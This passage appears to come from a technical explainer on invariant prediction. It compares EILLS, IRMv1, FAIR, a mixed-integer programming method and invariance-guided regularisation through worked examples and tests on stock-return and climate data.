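The indicator 1{v_j ≠ 0} is 1 if the predictor uses feature j and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty therefore applies to any correlation, within each environment, between the errors and a feature in use. It has to ignore unused features. In Example A, the errors of (1, 0) have covariances 10 and 20 with X2, so a penalty on all features would rule out the right answer.

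EILLS is also stricter than IRMv1, whose penalty sums these covariances, weighted by the coefficients, so they can cancel. Such a cancellation is why IRMv1 admits the false predictor from the two-bit problem, which EILLS excludes.

The main condition is that any set containing a spurious feature must have different least-squares coefficients in at least two environments. "Spurious" here means correlated with the label noise on average over the environments. Fan and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the minimiser equals the true coefficient vector once γ is large enough. Two environments can be enough, however many features there are. When there are few features relative to the number of examples, the estimation error shrinks at the best rate possible for ordinary regression.

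Both examples meet the condition. Working through the three possible sets shows that EILLS returns exactly (1, 0) once γ exceeds about 158 in Example A and 3.3 in Example B. In Example A, the solution stays near (0.06, 0.94) below the threshold, then jumps to (1, 0).

The indicator makes the objective discontinuous. For a fixed set of features the problem is a convex quadratic, so the exact method solves one linear system per set and keeps the best result. This is instant for two features but impractical for 50. The hardness theorem shows that the difficulty is inherent to the problem, which remains NP-hard even under the condition that EILLS needs.

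### Faster searches and certified ones

FAIR, short for focused adversarial invariance regularisation, extends the idea to neural networks. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, train a predictor g against one opponent f_e per environment. The opponent may use only the features that g uses, and it tries to maximise

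E_e[(Y − g(X))·f_e(X) − ½f_e(X)²].

If f_e can be any function of those features, the best f_e is the average label given the features, minus g. The penalty is then half the mean square of that difference. It is zero in every environment only if g equals the average label given its features in each one, which is the exact IRM condition for a representation that selects features.

To train this by gradient steps, FAIR uses the Gumbel approximation, which replaces each on-or-off choice of a feature with a random number between 0 and 1 and gradually pushes these numbers towards 0 or 1 during training. This avoids listing the sets. FAIR's statistical theory is strong, but it applies to the global solution of the min-max problem, which training is not guaranteed to find.

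How well such relaxations work seems to depend on the data. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* reports that a Gumbel version of EILLS rarely selected any variables in its simulations. Knight, Jobe and Duan (2025), in *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models*, write each coefficient as a product a·b, where a replaces the indicator and lies between 0 and 1. They update a and b in turn, which is much faster than an exhaustive search. They acknowledge that the objective is non-convex, and they don't prove that their procedure reaches the global minimum.

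Other work has measured how the exact methods scale. In *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025), the running time of ICP, which tests every set of features, grew exponentially with the number of variables. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) compares methods on up to 450 variables. At that size, every method except the paper's own approximate one ran on 10 features preselected by an ordinary sparse regression, which can drop a cause or keep an effect.

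The October 2026 paper on mixed-integer programming instead keeps the exact problem and improves the search. It gives each environment its own coefficient vector and each feature a switch that is 0 or 1. If the switch is 0, the feature's coefficient must be zero in every environment, and if it is 1, the errors must be uncorrelated with the feature in every environment. The objective is the average risk plus a penalty on differences between the environments' coefficients and between their risks.

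At a least-squares solution, the risk equals E_e[Y²] − vᵀu_e, which is linear in v, so penalising squared differences in risk gives a convex penalty. In general the risk is quadratic, and the penalty would be quartic, as in IRMv1. The switches are the only non-convex part of the problem.

If we let the switches take any value between 0 and 1, we get a convex problem whose minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. The solver fixes switches one at a time and discards a branch of possible sets when its lower bound is no better than the best solution so far. If it stops early, it still reports how far from optimal the current solution could be, which IRMv1 training cannot do. In the paper's simulations, the running time rose rapidly with the number of features. A heuristic that adds or removes one feature at a time was far faster and gave essentially the same estimates, but it does not bound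 how far its solution is from optimal.

Requiring equal risks helps in some cases where EILLS fails. In one example from the paper, a variable caused by the label has a coefficient of ½ in both environments when used alone, so EILLS counts it as invariant. Its risks are 1 and 1.5, so it fails the equal-risk requirement. But the requirement also reintroduces the assumption that the label noise is the same across environments. This assumption holds in Example B, where the method gives (1, 0) once the penalty strength exceeds about 1.8. It does not hold in Example A, where the risks of X1 are 10 and 20. With the two parts of the penalty weighted equally, X1 therefore has a penalty of 100, while X2 alone has a penalty of about 0.001. For a large penalty strength, the certified global optimum uses only X2.

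### A weighted absolute-value penalty

Gu and colleagues' own method, *invariance-guided regularisation*, gives up on solving every case. First scale the features so that each has a second moment of 1 in the pooled data. With m environments, the method then minimises

(1/2m)·Σ_e R_e(v) + γ·Σ_j w_j|v_j|.

This is the lasso, a standard form of least squares with a penalty on absolute values, except that each feature has its own weight. The weight w_j measures how much the feature's regression changes between environments. In the simplest version, k = 1, we regress the label on feature j alone. Let b_ej be its slope in environment e and b_j its slope in the pooled data. Then

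w_j² = (1/m)·Σ_e E_e[X_j²]·(b_ej − b_j)²,

which is the average squared change in the feature's predictions. A feature with the same slope everywhere has weight zero and is free to use.

The weights are fixed before the fit, and absolute values are convex, so the whole problem is convex. Standard lasso software finds the global minimum.

For larger k, the method computes how much the regression changes for every set of at most k features that contains feature j, and uses the smallest change as j's weight. A feature then has no penalty if it belongs to any small invariant set. The hardness result still applies, but the difficulty is now all in computing the weights. With 199 features there are about 20,000 pairs and 1.3 million triples, but about 2 × 10¹⁶ sets of ten. The user decides how much of this computation to do by choosing k.

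### When it recovers the right predictor

Write v* for the true coefficients and ε = Y − v*ᵀX for the label noise, which is uncorrelated with the causes in every environment. "Causes" here means the features with non-zero true coefficients. Version k works if every cause belongs to some invariant set of at most k features. Gu and colleagues give conditions that ensure this:

- For k = 1, the causes are uncorrelated with each other in every environment.
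- For larger k, the causes fall into blocks of at most k features, and features in different blocks are uncorrelated in every environment.
- For any k, the environments change nothing that affects the label, directly or indirectly.

The first condition works because E_e[X_jY] = v*_j·E_e[X_j²] when the other causes are uncorrelated with X_j, so regressing Y on X_j alone gives the slope v*_j in every environment.

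The theorem also assumes the identification condition of EILLS. It states that the minimiser is exactly v* whenever γ is at least

γ* = max over spurious j of |average over e of E_e[X_jε]| / w_j.

At v*, the slope of the risk term in the direction of feature j is minus the average of E_e[X_jε]. For the causes, both this slope and the penalty are zero. A spurious feature has a coefficient of zero, and moving it in either direction raises the penalty at the rate γw_j. If γ ≥ γ*, this is at least the rate at which the risk can fall, so no small step from v* lowers the objective. Since the problem is convex, v* is the global minimum.

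A finite penalty is enough because of the corner. IRMv1 penalises squared terms, which are flat at zero, so its global minimum keeps some weight on X2 at every finite λ in both examples.

With k = 1, the method fails when the causes are correlated and the correlation changes between environments. Let Y = X1 + X2 + noise, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0 in one environment and ½ in the other. The slope on either feature alone is 1 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, so both features have weight ¼ even though both are causes. The fitted coefficients are both 1 − γ/5, which reaches zero at γ = 5. With k = 2, the pair is invariant, so both weights are zero and the method returns (1, 1) for every γ. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) also says the method relies on a stronger identification condition than EILLS.

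Even when the condition fails, the method minimises the worst-case risk over a set of possible new environments. These have the same Σ as the pooled data, but each cross-moment E[X_jY] can shift by up to γw_j. The shifts can raise the risk by at most 2γ·Σ_j w_j|v_j|, apart from any change in the label's own variance. Adding this to the average risk gives twice the objective above. The method protects most against changes in the features whose slopes already varied in training.

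### Both examples

Each example has only one cause, so the condition for k = 1 holds automatically. X1 has weight zero. The calculation for X2 follows.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of Y on X2 alone | 0.952 and 0.976 | 0.667 and 0.500 |
| Weight of X2 | 0.061 | 0.167 |
| Covariance of scaled X2 with label noise | 2.69 | 0.47 |
| Threshold γ* | 44.0 | 2.83 |
| Solution at γ = 0 | (0.06, 0.94) | (0.67, 0.33) |
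| Solution at γ = γ*/2 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.83, 0.17) |
| Solution at γ ≥ γ* | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The coefficients are in the original units. As γ rises from 0 to the threshold, the solution moves in a straight line from the ERM predictor to the invariant one, whereas the EILLS solution jumps. The threshold doesn't depend on the label's units, which cancel in the ratio, so the user avoids one of the problems with choosing λ in IRMv1.

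Example A needs a γ about 16 times as large for two reasons. X2 is almost a perfect copy of the label in both environments, so its slope barely changes and its weight is small. X2 also contains much more of the label noise, so using it lowers the ERM loss more.

The bounded game, ISR-Cov, the causal Dantzig, NegDRO, DRIG and DARE all rely on X2 in Example A. Invariance-guided regularisation does not, because it tests whether the slope on a feature is constant and does not restrict the variance of the label noise. But these cases, with one cause and two features, are close to the easiest the method could face.

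With finite data, Example A becomes much harder. The estimated slopes on X1 differ a little between environments by chance, so X1 gets a positive weight too. With 1,000 examples per environment, this weight is typically around 0.08, which is larger than the true weight of X2, so no value of γ keeps X1 and removes X2. With 100,000 examples per environment, the weight of X1 falls to about 0.008, and a γ of about 49 gives roughly (0.90, 0). In Example B, 1,000 examples are already enough to get about (0.94, 0) at γ = 3.1. A weak signal of non-invariance requires a large γ, which also magnifies the sampling error in the weights. The main term of Gu and colleagues' error bound is likewise proportional to γ.

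### Stock returns and climate data

Gu and colleagues tested the method, with k = 2, on the daily returns of 100 large American companies. They predicted the return of one property company, either American Tower or Simon Property Group, from the other 99 returns on the same day and all 100 from the day before. The training environments were two periods of 100 days, starting in August 2018. They used the next 200 days to choose the penalty strengths and four further periods of 100 days for testing.

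The table gives R², the share of the label's variation that the predictions explain, in the worst of the four test periods. A negative value means the predictions are worse than always predicting zero. PCMCI+ is a method for finding causal links in time series.

| Method | American Tower | Simon Property |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance-guided regularisation | 0.131 ± 0.074 | 0.048 ± 0.039 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.051 ± 0.075 | −0.057 ± 0.041 |
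| Causal Dantzig | −0.150 ± 0.296 | −0.006 ± 0.072 |
| Anchor regression or lasso | −0.199 ± 0.097 | −0.018 ± 0.021 |
| DRIG | −0.553 ± 0.309 | −0.201 ± 0.099 |

Anchor regression and the lasso share a row, presumably because Gu and colleagues centred the data within each environment, which leaves no mean shifts for anchor regression to use.

Invariance-guided regularisation has the best average in both columns and is the only method above zero in both. It still explains little of the variation, and its lead over PCMCI+ on American Tower is about one standard deviation. The ± figures understate the uncertainty. They are standard deviations over 100 repetitions, each trained on a random 90 of the 100 days in each environment and tested on the same four periods. They measure how much the results vary when a few training days are left out, but the data cover only one market history and two companies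 from the same sector.

A second test used climate records, with 1950 and 2000 as the training environments, 2010 for choosing the penalty strengths and 2020 for testing. The method had the lowest average error on all four quantities, including air temperature and surface pressure. Its advantage over anchor regression, the runner-up each time, was only about 3%, less than one standard deviation in every case. Results with k = 1, 2 and 3 were similar in both applications, so the extra computation for larger sets made little difference on these data.
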